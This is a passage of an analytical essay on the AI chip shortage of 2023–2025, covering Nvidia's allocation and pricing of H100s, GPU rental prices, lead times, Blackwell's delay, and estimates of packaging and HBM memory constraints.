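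Some of Pascal's sources also thought Nvidia gave fewer H100s to clouds that designed rival chips. Google had its TPUs and Amazon its Inferentia and Trainium chips, while Oracle had nothing comparable. Pascal calls this speculation in one passage but states it as Nvidia's preference in another. The launch dates of H100 cloud services support it only weakly. Nvidia (2023) listed Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft in March 2023 among the clouds offering or preparing H100 services. Google began a private preview in May, which fits the idea, but Amazon was on the March list despite having its own chips.

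Pascal says that a customer who committed to a larger order, paid more in advance and looked like a low risk would get a larger allocation. Huang described a simpler process in April 2026 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who is not the Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis. In Dwarkesh Patel's *Jensen Huang*, Huang says that Nvidia forecasts demand with its customers and then serves orders first in, first out, though it may pass over a customer whose data center is not ready. He answers "We never do that" when asked whether the highest bidder gets the chips.

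An early, firm order would help a customer under either description. A special allocation for a favored start-up fits less well with first in, first out. In the same interview, Huang rejects the suggestion that Nvidia divides chips to keep small cloud companies in business, but he says that CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's support. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cautions in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that Huang is promoting his company's interests. Huang was also speaking almost three years after the events.

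### Who received them

Nvidia does not publish its shipments by customer. The main outside estimates come from Omdia and cover Hopper, the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H100.

| Customer | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 150,000 | 485,000 |
| Meta | 150,000 | 224,000 |
| Amazon | 50,000 | 196,000 |
| Google | 50,000 | 169,000 |
| Oracle | 50,000 | about 126,000 |
| Tencent | 50,000 | about 230,000 |

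The 2024 numbers come from Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft bought twice as many Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, except for Oracle's. Oracle's number is calculated from *Some stats on AMD vs NVDA AI processors*, a forum copy of a news report, which lists 163,000 GPUs for Oracle, 23 percent of them from AMD.

News outlets disagreed about what period the 2023 H100 numbers covered. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3* treats them as one quarter's sales, while Thurrott's *Microsoft and Meta to Receive 3x as Many Nvidia GPUs* treats them as totals by the end of the year. PC Gamer's *Nvidia sells half a million AI chips and bags $14.5 billion* supports the quarterly reading by multiplying half a million chips by a price of $20,000 to $40,000. The result is $10 billion to $20 billion, a range that includes Nvidia's actual data-center revenue of $14.5 billion for the quarter. But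 that revenue also included sales of networking equipment and older chips. At $30,000 each, 500,000 H100s alone would have cost $15 billion, more than the total.

The annual reading is therefore more plausible, but the totals may be too low. Nvidia estimated that one unnamed customer indirectly accounted for about 19 percent, or $11.6 billion, of its revenue in the year to January 2024. Even if a third of that was spent on other products, the rest would have paid for more than 250,000 H100s at $30,000 each.

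The ranking is probably more reliable than the totals. Palazzolo, in *All I Want For Christmas is GPUs*, showed Omdia's customer breakdown to chip experts and AI practitioners, who found it "directionally accurate". Patel and Wong (2023), in *Meta's Bizarre AI Infrastructure Choice Costs Them $100s of Millions*, had expected Meta to buy more H100s that year than anyone else. That forecast supports the figure of 100,000 for Meta in Pascal's sum over the figure of 25,000.

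Microsoft received about three times as many chips as Google in both years. That fits the suspicion that Nvidia favored clouds without rival chips, but Google also needed fewer Nvidia chips because it had TPUs, and Microsoft was designing its own AI chip. Oracle is perhaps better evidence, because it received 50,000 chips, as many as Amazon, although its cloud business was far smaller. However, Omdia counted deliveries, not orders, so its figures can't show whom Nvidia turned down.

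### What an H100 cost

Most buyers wanted the SXM version of the H100, which came in servers with four or eight GPUs. According to Pascal, Nvidia's own eight-GPU server, the DGX H100, cost $460,000, including $100,000 for required support. Without support, that came to $45,000 per GPU, including a share of the processors, memory and networking. Similar servers from other makers cost $300,000 to $380,000. The PCIe version, a card that fits an ordinary server, sold for about $30,000 to $32,000.

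*GPU Shortage Intensifies*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports prices of $40,000 to $51,000 for second-hand H100s on eBay, compared with an original retail price of about $33,000. A premium of 21 to 55 percent on a used chip is what one would expect if the original seller charged less than the clearing price. But buyers of single cards on eBay were a small and probably impatient part of the market, so the clearing price for Nvidia's whole output may have been lower than the eBay prices.

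During the shortage, Nvidia also offered members of its start-up program about $50,000 off each DGX server, for up to eight servers. A company trying to get the most money for every chip would be unlikely to offer such discounts unless it expected the start-ups to become large customers later.

Rental prices were inconsistent. One customer told Pascal that Oracle had asked for close to $4 an hour for an A100, the H100's predecessor, nearly twice what Google had quoted for the same chip and contract length. Oracle would have had trouble finding customers at that price if they could freely choose Google instead. It could charge more if Google had no chips left to rent, but a single anonymous quote is weak evidence.

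Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, rose from 63.3 percent in the quarter ending January 2023 to 76.0 percent a year later. Nvidia attributes the increase mainly to the growth of its data-center business and partly to cheaper components. The figure covers the whole company, including its gaming chips. It is also weak evidence about H100 prices, because a margin that is already high changes little when prices change. If Nvidia had raised all its prices by 20 percent with the same costs and unit sales, the margin would have risen only from 76 to 80 percent.

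### Why Nvidia left a queue

Nvidia could have raised its prices until the queue disappeared. Pascal thought it was doing so "to some extent". Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that charging more when demand rises is bad business practice, and that Nvidia honors the prices it quotes. Such a policy slows price changes even if new customers receive higher quotes. In Arrow's model, this corresponds to a small *k*, which produces a long queue and a price far below the clearing price.

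There are commercial reasons for such restraint. Customers plan data centers years ahead and want to know what the next generation of chips will cost. A company that has paid double in a shortage has a strong reason to look for another supplier afterward. In 2023, switching to AMD took work because most AI software ran on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. One cloud executive guessed that the switch would take two months, while an engineer thought it would take far less. Either way, most of the work would only have to be done once. If Nvidia had added $10,000 to the price of an H100, a customer buying 10,000 of them would have paid an extra $100 million, enough to hire many engineers to adapt its software.

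Robison (2024), in *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply*, suggests that customers who thought Nvidia had favorites might turn to AMD or order more chips than they needed. An auction would have created a similar danger, because the richest buyers could have taken most of the H100s. Small cloud providers would have suffered first, and Nvidia would have become more dependent on companies that were designing their own accelerators.

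Regulators gave Nvidia another reason to be careful in allocating and pricing its chips. By early 2024, Nvidia had disclosed that the French competition authority was collecting information about the markets for graphics cards and cloud services, and that authorities in the European Union and China had asked about its GPU sales and how it allocated supply. These inquiries were not findings of wrongdoing, but selling every scarce chip to the highest bidder would have invited more inquiries.

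The quoted price may also understate what buyers gave up. A customer who paid early, committed to a larger order and told Nvidia who would use the chips was giving Nvidia more than the price. Where Nvidia owned part of the customer, it could also profit from the customer's growth. If so, the gap between the real price and the clearing price was smaller than the eBay prices suggest.

The queue shows that buyers wanted more H100s than they could get at about $30,000, but not how many they would have wanted at $50,000. It also overstates firm demand, because customers could usually cancel orders without penalty. Some buyers were waiting for a particular product. Pascal reports long waits for servers with eight GPUs but short ones for servers with four.

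Still, the queue is hard to explain if budgets were the limit, because Nvidia would then have had unsold chips. Palazzolo reports that venture capitalists were offering start-ups access to GPUs to persuade them to accept investment, so at least those start-ups could get money more easily than chips.

### Whether Nvidia held back output

In an online discussion about pausing AI development, one participant argued that part of the shortage was what economists expect of a monopoly, which produces less to earn more. Robison cites a figure that puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at over 80 percent. If Nvidia was deliberately limiting output, the shortage is better evidence of its pricing power than of how many chips factories could make.

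A monopolist normally holds back output because it can sell more only by lowering its price for everyone. In an invented example, suppose customers would buy 600,000 H100s a quarter at $30,000 each, and 100,000 fewer for every $10,000 increase in price. Each chip costs $7,000 to make. A monopolist with unlimited manufacturing capacity would earn the most by selling 415,000 chips a quarter at $48,500 each. Competing sellers would drive the price down toward $7,000 and sell about 830,000.

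If factories can make only 400,000 chips a quarter, a monopolist and competing sellers would both sell all of them at the clearing price of $50,000. At $30,000, the seller would give up $8 billion a quarter and leave 200,000 orders unfilled.

A monopolist that restricted output for profit would have charged more and had no queue. Nvidia had a queue, so it could have sold another H100 without lowering its price. At its average margin, each extra chip sold for $30,000 would have brought in almost $23,000 of gross profit. The objection that Nvidia restricted output for profit would be stronger if capacity were plentiful. If factories could make 800,000 chips, the monopolist in the example would still sell only 415,000.

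Nvidia's dealings with suppliers also suggest that it was not deliberately restricting supply. In May 2023 its finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company had bought substantially more supply for the second half of the year than for the first. Patel and colleagues reported that Nvidia was trying to increase production drastically, and in August SemiAnalysis said that Nvidia's inability to do so was the main limit on AI construction. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to Reportedly Triple Output of Compute GPUs in 2024* described a plan to make up to two million H100s in 2024.

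Nvidia also backed its statements and plans with money. By January 2024 it had promised suppliers $16.1 billion for components and manufacturing capacity, and had prepaid another $5.0 billion, which Kress said on the February call was meant to reserve capacity. The $16.1 billion was down from the previous quarter. Nvidia's explanation is that suppliers were delivering some components faster, so it did not have to order them as far ahead. Its forecast of higher revenue for the next quarter fits that explanation better than the possibility that it was starting to hold back.

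By then, quarterly data-center revenue had grown more than fourfold since early 2023. Higher prices could explain only part of this, so Nvidia must have been shipping many more chips.

Market power may have mattered earlier, when Nvidia decided how much capacity to order for 2023. Suppose that an unsold chip wastes $7,000 and a lost sale costs $23,000 in profit. If customers who can't get a chip buy from somebody else, it pays to order another chip whenever the chance of selling it is above 23 percent, which favors ordering generously. If customers have no good alternative and simply wait, ordering too little only delays the sale, and Nvidia loses much less profit by being cautious.

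Nvidia had another reason to be cautious, because its supply chain had "swung from severe shortage to excess" in 2022, according to its *2023 Annual Report* (2023). A company with unsold stock would hesitate to reserve packaging lines for demand that had not yet appeared. Public evidence doesn't show how much of Nvidia's restraint came from this caution and how much from having few rivals. Customers did not wait indefinitely. Omdia estimates that AMD supplied 43 percent of the GPUs Meta received in 2024, most of a year after AMD released its competing MI300 chips.

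## 2024: shorter waits, cheaper rentals and the change to Blackwell

In February 2024, UBS analysts told clients that the lead time for an H100 had fallen from 8–11 months to 3–4 months, and suggested that Nvidia's growth might soon peak (Tom's Hardware, *Wait times for Nvidia's AI GPUs ease to three to four months*). By April the wait was down to 8–12 weeks, the shortest yet for the chip (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's H100 AI GPU shortages ease as lead times drop*). H100 rentals became cheaper during the year, and some companies that had rushed to get chips in 2023 began renting theirs out.

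Nvidia's own results and forecasts, however, suggest that supply was still short. Its data-center revenue rose every quarter, and it told investors that it could not meet demand for either the H200 (an H100 with faster memory) or Blackwell (the generation of chips that followed Hopper).

### What a lead time measures

If a seller fills orders in turn at a steady rate, a new customer waits for as long as it takes to work through the backlog:

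wait = backlog / output

The backlog is the number of chips that customers have ordered but not yet received. Output is the number the seller delivers each month. The wait can shrink because buyers want fewer chips or because factories make more, and the lead time alone does not show which happened.

Waits can shorten faster than the backlog shrinks, as a hypothetical example shows. If output is 150,000 chips a month, a little above the rate SemiAnalysis reported for 2023, a nine-month wait means a backlog of 1.35 million chips. If output then rises to 250,000 a month and the wait falls to 3.5 months, the backlog is 875,000. The wait has fallen by 61 percent and the backlog by 35 percent. With an unchanged backlog, the extra output would still have cut the wait to 5.4 months, so higher output accounts for about two-thirds of the reduction in the wait.

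The example also shows why UBS worried that growth could cool within two or three quarters, even though it raised its earnings forecasts for Nvidia. Suppose the change took four months and output rose steadily. The seller delivered about 800,000 chips while its backlog fell by 475,000, so new orders minus cancellations were 325,000, or about 81,000 a month. If orders continued at that rate, the rest of the backlog would last another five months, after which sales would drop from 250,000 chips a month to about 81,000.

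TechSpot suggests that waits may have shortened either because Nvidia was preparing for capacity to outgrow future orders or because it was already shipping more chips than customers were ordering. Tom's Hardware suggests that TSMC may have expanded CoWoS faster than expected, and that American export restrictions may have freed chips that Nvidia would otherwise have sold in China. It doubts that China could account for the whole change. The formula supports that doubt, because if output had stayed constant, Chinese orders would have had to make up 61 percent of the backlog in the example to explain it.

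In April 2024 the wait for an H100 was 8 to 12 weeks, close to the eight or so weeks that packaging, assembly and testing take, as one would expect if budgets were the limit. Most of the H100s then on order were probably already being made, not waiting for production to start.

### Precautionary and duplicate orders

The 2023 backlog may have overstated real demand. Buyers may have ordered more chips than they expected to need as a precaution, or placed duplicate orders with several sellers and later cancelled most of them.

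Such orders can multiply quickly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that customers need 600,000 chips a quarter and the seller can deliver 400,000, so every customer receives two-thirds of its order. If they all raise their orders by half to make up the difference, orders rise to 900,000 and each customer receives 44 percent of its order. Another round of increases takes orders to 1.35 million, more than twice what customers need, and each customer still receives the same number of chips as before. Once output reaches 600,000, customers can cancel their orders for the other 750,000 chips without going short.

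In February 2024 the technology news site The Information reported early signs that the shortage was easing. Tom's Hardware's *Buyers of Nvidia's highest-end H100 AI GPU are reportedly reselling them* says that some companies were reducing orders or reselling H100s, because the chips had become easier to get and unused ones were expensive to keep. Longport's *The "shortage" of GPUs is starting to ease* (2024), a summary of the same report, adds that more than six companies found H100s relatively easy to rent. The chief executive of one, VMind AI, said that Google's cloud now had H100s available, after having none three months earlier. Amazon had begun renting GPUs by the day or week, so customers no longer had to choose between long contracts and whatever was available that hour. OpenAI and other developers of large models still could not get enough GPUs.

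Nvidia does not publish figures for cancelled orders, but large cancellations would have shown up in its accounts. Revenue would have fallen as soon as supply caught up with real demand, unsold chips would have accumulated, and Nvidia would have cut its commitments to suppliers. The figures below come from Nvidia's results filings, *Form 8-K* (2024) and *Form 8-K* (2025).

| Quarter ending | Data-center revenue | Change from previous quarter | Gross margin, whole company |
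|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $18.4 billion | +27% | 76.0% |
| April 2024 | $22.6 billion | +23% | 78.4% |
| July 2024 | $26.3 billion | +16% | 75.1% |
| October 2024 | $30.8 billion | +17% | 74.6% |
| January 2025 | $35.6 billion | +16% | 73.0% |

Percentage growth slowed, but revenue kept rising by roughly $4 billion to $5 billion a quarter, and the fall that UBS had thought possible did not happen. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $16.1 billion in January 2024 to $27.8 billion in July and $30.8 billion in January 2025. Its inventory nearly doubled over the year, to $10.1 billion, but so did its data-center revenue. Nvidia attributed its lower margins to write-downs on faulty Blackwell material and the higher cost of its new systems.

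The mix of products behind that total changed. In the quarter to January 2025, Blackwell brought in $11.0 billion. That leaves about $24.6 billion for the rest of the data-center business, mostly Hopper chips and networking equipment, down 20 percent from $30.8 billion a quarter earlier. This drop is the closest match in the accounts to what UBS had feared. Customers may have held back Hopper orders to wait for Blackwell. But Nvidia had said in November that supply constraints affected Hopper too, so it may also have made fewer Hopper chips than it could have sold.

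These results rule out that most of the 2023 queue consisted of duplicate orders. They are much weaker evidence about precautionary orders, because Nvidia's revenue also included H100s that companies bought and received but didn't need. That surplus would show up later as idle chips or capacity for rent.

### What an H100 cost by the hour

The most detailed public series of rental prices is in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Its composite index averages prices across clouds and rental marketplaces, giving extra weight to the largest clouds. On-demand rental lets a customer stop at any time. For one-year contracts, the range covers the middle half of surveyed prices, and customers typically pay a quarter in advance.

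| Period | Composite index | On demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | – | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | – | $2.65–3.30 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $5.78 | – | $2.50–3.10 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | $4.44 | $3.45 | $2.15–2.45 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
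| December 2025 | $2.81 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–2.00 |

The contract prices are probably the best guide to what most customers paid. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains that companies rent most GPU capacity under contracts of at least six months, at prices they negotiate in private. Clouds change their posted on-demand prices only occasionally, when too few or too many of their machines are in use, so those prices tend to lag behind the market. SemiAnalysis gets its contract figures by surveying more than 100 buyers and sellers, and checks the figures against actual deals, some of which it arranges itself.

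The midpoint of the contract range fell by a third, from about $2.98 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.00 at the end of 2024, and then to about $1.73 by December 2025. SemiAnalysis's composite index fell faster, by 41 percent to the end of 2024 and 58 percent over the whole period. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) cites a separate index from the company Silicon Data, which fell 23 percent, from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. The composite index fell by a similar amount, 25 percent, between the corresponding quarters.

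Contract prices hardly moved during 2023, when the queue for H100s was longest. Cloud providers, like Nvidia, seem to have rationed their chips partly by means other than price. Cheah writes in *$2 H100s*, an October 2024 article on the rental market, that the providers pressed start-ups to commit for three to five years and to pay at least half of the money in advance.

The article contrasts a peak of $8 an hour in 2023 with less than $2 in 2024, a much steeper fall than in either index. But $8 is what desperate founders paid, while the price below $2 is for small amounts of H100 time, often sold at auction and for only days or weeks. Cheah's figure for the start of 2024, about $2.85 from several providers, is well inside SemiAnalysis's contract range.

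The fall in rental prices in 2024 and 2025 partly reflects spare capacity. SemiAnalysis says that before late 2025, clouds had a larger stock of GPUs to rent out and competed on price to keep them busy. Prices for an old chip might also fall during a shortage, because newer chips do more work per dollar. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) gave that reason in March 2025 when they called GPU rental a buyers' market, especially for Hopper. But an older chip's price need not fall if customers need every chip they can find, and one-year H100 contracts became more expensive again in early 2026.

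Lower rents also made new H100s less attractive to buy. Cheah estimates that buying one, installing it in a data center and keeping it running cost about $50,000, excluding electricity and cooling. A chip in constant use earned that back in about 15 months at $4.70 an hour, but took almost three years at $2.00. Allowing for further price falls over a five-year life, Cheah calculates that a new H100 would earn less than the stock market if it rented for less than $2.85 an hour, and would lose money below $1.65. By the end of 2024, the typical contract price was between those two figures, so small cloud companies had little reason to buy H100s even though they could get them within weeks.

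Cheah's company serves open models to customers, so he gains from cheap GPUs, which may bias his advice to rent rather than buy. His thresholds are also optimistic for owners, because he assumes every chip is always in use.

### How reserved capacity came back on the market

Much of the cheap capacity came from companies that had reserved it in 2023. According to Cheah, start-ups planning to train their own models had signed contracts at $4 an hour or more to get priority for a new cluster. Some waited six months or longer for the machines. Meanwhile, Meta and others released powerful models, including Llama 3, that anyone could download, and many start-ups decided to adapt one of these instead of training their own.

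Adapting a model usually takes one to four servers, according to Cheah, while training even a fairly small one from scratch takes 16 or more. A start-up could therefore be left with most of its cluster idle and years remaining on the contract. It owed the money either way, so renting the cluster out at $2 an hour was better than leaving it unused, even if the start-up was paying $4. Marketplaces such as SF Compute and Vast.ai, and clouds such as Together AI and Runpod, found customers for the machines. These start-ups could undercut any cloud that still had to recover the cost of its chips.

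Larger developers added to the surplus by leaving the rental market. Meta, xAI and, through Microsoft, OpenAI were building their own clusters because the largest rental clusters were becoming too small for them. Cheah estimated that fewer than 50 teams worldwide might want 16 or more H100 servers for training at any one time, and that more than 50 clusters of that size existed. These are one person's estimates and leave out the demand for running models, but they are consistent with the falling prices.

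Resale puts idle chips to use without adding to the total number, so the computing power available to small users in 2024 could grow faster than Nvidia's shipments.

### Blackwell arrives late

Nvidia warned of a Blackwell shortage before it released the chip. In February 2024, Kress, its finance chief, said the company expected its next generation "to be supply constrained as demand far exceeds supply" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia expects next-gen Blackwell GPUs to be supply constrained*). On the May earnings call, she said that H100 supply was improving but that the H200 remained constrained. She added that demand for the H200 and Blackwell was well ahead of supply and might stay so "well into next year" (Nvidia, *Earnings Call Transcript*, 2024).

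Huang said on the same call that Blackwell production shipments would start in the second quarter of Nvidia's fiscal year, which ran from May to July, and increase in the third. He said customers would have data centers running in the fourth quarter, which began in November.

In August, The Information reported a design flaw in Blackwell. Later that month, Nvidia acknowledged that it had changed a Blackwell mask to improve production yield (Fortune, 2024). A mask is the stencil that a lithography machine uses to project the circuit pattern onto a wafer. The old pattern had evidently left too many chips unusable. According to Quartz, Huang said "there were no functional changes necessary", so the corrected chip would do what the original design was meant to do.

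Nvidia now expected production to ramp up in the fourth quarter, with several billion dollars of sales by the end of January 2025. Fortune notes that this still met an earlier promise of shipments in the second half of the year. But compared with the May schedule, the ramp-up had slipped by one quarter and the first production shipments had slipped by two quarters. Nvidia shipped only 13,000 Blackwell samples from August to October, according to Nvidia (2024).

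Blackwell also needed different packaging. Each large Blackwell GPU joins two logic dies that work as one, which makes the package much bigger than an H100's. Blackwell's CoWoS-L packaging replaces the single silicon interposer of the H100's CoWoS-S with small silicon bridges for the densest connections and a cheaper organic material for the rest. Huang told reporters in Taiwan in January 2025 that Nvidia was converting CoWoS-S capacity to CoWoS-L and that its total packaging capacity was growing. The older lines could keep packaging Hopper chips while Blackwell was late, which may be one reason Hopper sales held up through October.

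In August, Kress said that Hopper supply had improved, according to Nvidia's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2024). In November, she said that Hopper and Blackwell both had "certain supply constraints" and that demand for Blackwell would exceed supply for several quarters of the next fiscal year, according to ABC News' *Nvidia beats earnings expectations as investors eye demand for Blackwell AI chips*. Neither statement includes a number. Hopper supply may have improved but still fallen short of demand, or it may have tightened again as Nvidia moved packaging and memory to Blackwell.

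The yield problem limited supply in the summer of 2024, and neither more money from customers nor more packaging lines could have fixed it then, because Nvidia had to correct the design and TSMC had to make new wafers from it. But the delay was short. Blackwell sales reached $11.0 billion in the first full quarter of shipments, well above what "several billion" would suggest.

A queue for a new chip is also weaker evidence of a lasting shortage than a queue for an established one. By October, Nvidia was describing Blackwell as sold out for the next year, according to the introduction to Cheah's article. Output of a new chip starts near zero, so the simple formula exaggerates the wait. If customers have ordered 600,000 chips and the seller delivers 20,000 in the first month, the formula gives a wait of 30 months. But if deliveries then rise by 20,000 every month, the seller clears the backlog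 in the eighth month.

### Who was still short of chips

For the H100, the shortage more or less ended in 2024. From about April, a buyer with money could get more H100s in roughly the time it took to make them, or rent them sooner for less than in 2023. Factory capacity still mattered, since waits would have grown again if every large buyer had doubled its order at once, but it was no longer the first obstacle for a typical H100 buyer.

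The evidence that the H200 and Blackwell were in short supply comes mainly from Nvidia, which benefits when investors believe that demand exceeds supply. However, Nvidia also nearly doubled its purchase commitments in a year, which it would have been unlikely to do if it had doubted its order book.

Small buyers may instead have run out of money or of uses for the chips while the largest ones kept buying. According to Cheah, free models removed the need for many training runs, and investors became less willing to fund new model developers. Nvidia's accounts do not show whether small buyers left. Large cloud companies bought about 45 percent of its data-center products in the quarter to July 2024 and about 50 percent in the quarter to January 2025. On those figures, sales to all other buyers still grew, from about $14 billion to $18 billion, but these buyers include Meta, Tesla and xAI, which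 were building some of the largest clusters in the world.

The third possibility is that the shortage moved to the newest chips and the largest clusters. It fits well with the second, since a surplus of small clusters is of little use to a company that needs a large one. Nvidia says Meta trained Llama 3 on a cluster of 24,000 H100s. Meta would have needed almost 190 clusters of 128 GPUs (16 servers with eight each) to match that, and it could not have trained one model efficiently across so many separate sites. Cheah expected large clusters with fast networks to keep renting for at least $2.90 an hour when small lots cost less than $2.

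This explanation works better for training than for running models. A trained model can run on one or a few servers, and its developer can spread copies across many places. Nvidia estimated in 2024 that running models accounted for about 40 percent of its data-center revenue. If the largest developers had been badly short of capacity to serve users, as OpenAI was in 2023, they could have rented the small clusters that start-ups were offering, and the price would have stopped falling. SemiAnalysis describes AI laboratories doing roughly that in early 2026, when they took shorter contracts to supplement their own clusters and renewed their contracts for old H100s. In 2024 they rented too little of that capacity to stop prices from falling.

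## 2024 and 2025: measuring which chip components ran short

By mid-2024 a buyer could get H100s within weeks, but Nvidia could not make enough Blackwells. Sales figures alone do not show which component limited Blackwell production. In 2026, Epoch AI published estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and over 90 percent of its HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic wafers, meaning those made with 3 to 5 nm processes.

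Epoch AI infers that packaging and memory, which few other products used, were the main limits on AI chip production that year.

### From chip sales to wafers and memory

Chip designers do not publish how many components they use, so Epoch AI works backward from sales. It divides each company's revenue from AI chips by estimated prices to get the number of chips, and then converts chips into components:

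CoWoS wafers = chips / (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

logic wafers = chips / (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

HBM cost = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte / packaging yield

The "dies per wafer" term in the second formula accounts for chips that contain more than one die. Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because a failed package also wastes the logic and memory inside it.

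To make a million H200s, for example, TSMC would need about 36,800 packaging wafers if 28 packages fit on each wafer, as for the H100, and 97 percent of them work. It would also need about 24,500 logic wafers if 60 dies fit on each wafer and 70 percent of those work. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM, so at an assumed $15 per gigabyte, the memory would cost about $2.2 billion in total.

Chips that have been made but not yet sold also use components. To count them, Epoch AI takes the inventory values that Nvidia and AMD report at cost and divides the AI chip portion by the estimated cost of making one chip, which is $3,480 for an H200. Because Google's and Amazon's manufacturing partners hold the unfinished chips, the annual estimate makes no such adjustment for those two companies and probably understates their component use slightly.

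Some of the chips went unsold because of export rules. Epoch AI estimates that American restrictions in April 2025 left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, a chip it made for China. Reuters reported that Nvidia also had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, which it probably meant to sell there. If each of these chips took as much packaging as an H100, together they used about 50,000 CoWoS wafers, or roughly 8 percent of 2025 capacity, but added no computing power while in storage.

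Epoch AI also has to match chips to the period when factories made their parts. Its annual estimate assumes a lag before sale of about 16 weeks for logic and 8 weeks for packaging and memory, so the logic dies in chips sold in 2025 would mostly have been made between September 2024 and August 2025. Because supply was growing, the same number of chips takes up a larger share of supply when matched to the earlier period.

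Epoch AI estimates the supply of logic wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated wafer price, then scaling up the result because TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's advanced capacity. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, $8.01 billion of 3 nm revenue at $20,000 a wafer comes to about 400,000 wafers, compared with SemiAnalysis's estimate of 385,000. Epoch AI estimates CoWoS capacity by drawing straight lines between analysts' year-end estimates. It estimates the size of the HBM market by dividing SK Hynix's or Micron's HBM revenue by that company's market share, and checks the totals against Micron's market estimates of $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

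Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI gives each a low, central and high value. According to its *FAQ*, it then draws 10,000 random combinations and publishes the median result, with a range that contains the middle 90 percent of draws.

Epoch AI's results agree fairly well with other estimates. It estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, while JPMorgan estimates 192,000. The gap is wider for Google's TPUs, with Epoch AI estimating 51,000 wafers in 2024 and 81,000 in 2025, and JPMorgan estimating 70,000 and 96,000. However, JPMorgan counts everything packaged for Broadcom, which may include other customers' chips. Epoch AI also cites the industry site SemiWiki to support its figures for AMD and Google, but this is weaker confirmation because Epoch AI's CoWoS capacity figures come largely from the same site.

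The underlying sales estimates can also change. One revision described in Epoch AI's *Changelog* raised the estimated computing power of Google's TPUs by 36 percent but the estimated number of TPUs by only 5 percent. Component use depends mostly on the number of chips, so such a revision changes estimated component use less than estimated computing power. However, newer TPUs also carry more memory.

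### Packaging first, then memory

According to Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, the packaging shortage was worst in the winter of 2024–25. The four designers used 98 percent of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025. Their share fell to 83 percent in the second quarter and was between 84 and 86 percent for the rest of the year. For the first quarter of 2025, many of the random draws put demand above supply, which is impossible, so the 99 percent is best read as "about full".

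The timing fits Nvidia's production. Nvidia was making more Blackwells on the new CoWoS-L lines while still making H200s and H20s on the older ones. Taipei Times (2025) reported in January that Nvidia was selling Blackwells as fast as TSMC could make them and that packaging remained a bottleneck.

Memory became scarcer as packaging became easier to get. The four designers bought between 64 and 68 percent of the world's HBM during 2024, about 85 percent in the first quarter of 2025 and 97 percent in the last. Their share rose partly because each new chip needed more HBM. An H100 has 80 gigabytes and a B300, the later version of Blackwell, has 288.

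The other reason is that Chinese companies stocked up on HBM before American export controls ended most sales to them at the end of December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung sent them about 7 million stacks in December alone, which Epoch AI values at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. Buyers other than the four designers took about 36 percent of HBM that quarter and 15 percent in the next.

The loss of Chinese customers explains less of the change than these percentages suggest. By Epoch AI's figures, the four designers spent $19.4 billion more on HBM in 2025 than in 2024, while sales to everyone else fell by less than $3 billion. The other $17 billion or so came from growth in the market. If everyone else had bought as much as in 2024, the four designers would still have had about 82 percent. The stacks sent to China in December were also probably HBM2E, an older generation that Blackwell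 does not use, so the controls did not free stacks that Nvidia could have put straight into its latest chips. They may have freed production lines for newer memory.

The four designers' spending on components more than doubled in a year.

| Component | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion |
| CoWoS | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion |
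| Circuit boards, power parts and other | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Total | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion |

HBM accounted for almost two-thirds of the increase. Because the table measures spending rather than output, the increase combines more chips, more memory in each chip and changes in price. The table does show that buyers' budgets for accelerators were growing quickly enough to pay for the increase.

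### What a high share can prove

Epoch AI calculates the three percentages with different denominators. For CoWoS, it divides use by capacity, the number of wafers TSMC's lines could package. A share of 99 percent therefore means the lines were full, if the capacity estimate is right.

For HBM, it divides the four designers' purchases by total sales, so all buyers' shares add up to 100 percent whether the memory factories are full or half empty. Suppose memory makers could produce $10 billion of HBM in a quarter but sold only $5 billion, of which the four designers bought $4.5 billion. Their share would be 90 percent, even with half the capacity idle. The real figure of 97 percent shows who got the memory, but by itself it does not show whether more was available.

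The HBM share is also sensitive to the assumed price. Epoch AI estimates what the designers spent using an assumed price per gigabyte, then compares that with the market's actual revenue. If the assumed prices were 10 percent too high, an estimated share of 90 percent should have been 82 percent.

Memory makers' own statements are better evidence of a memory shortage. In March 2024, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said its HBM was sold out for the year and most of its 2025 supply was already allocated (Tom's Hardware). In May, SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said its HBM was sold out for 2024 and "almost sold out for 2025" (KED Global, 2024). By March 2025, both companies had sold all the HBM they planned to make that year. Reuters' *Micron forecasts upbeat quarterly revenue on strong AI memory chip demand* reports Micron's statement, and KED Global's *SK Hynix aims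 to lock in all 2026 HBM orders by mid-2025* adds that SK Hynix wanted to settle all its 2026 orders by the end of June.

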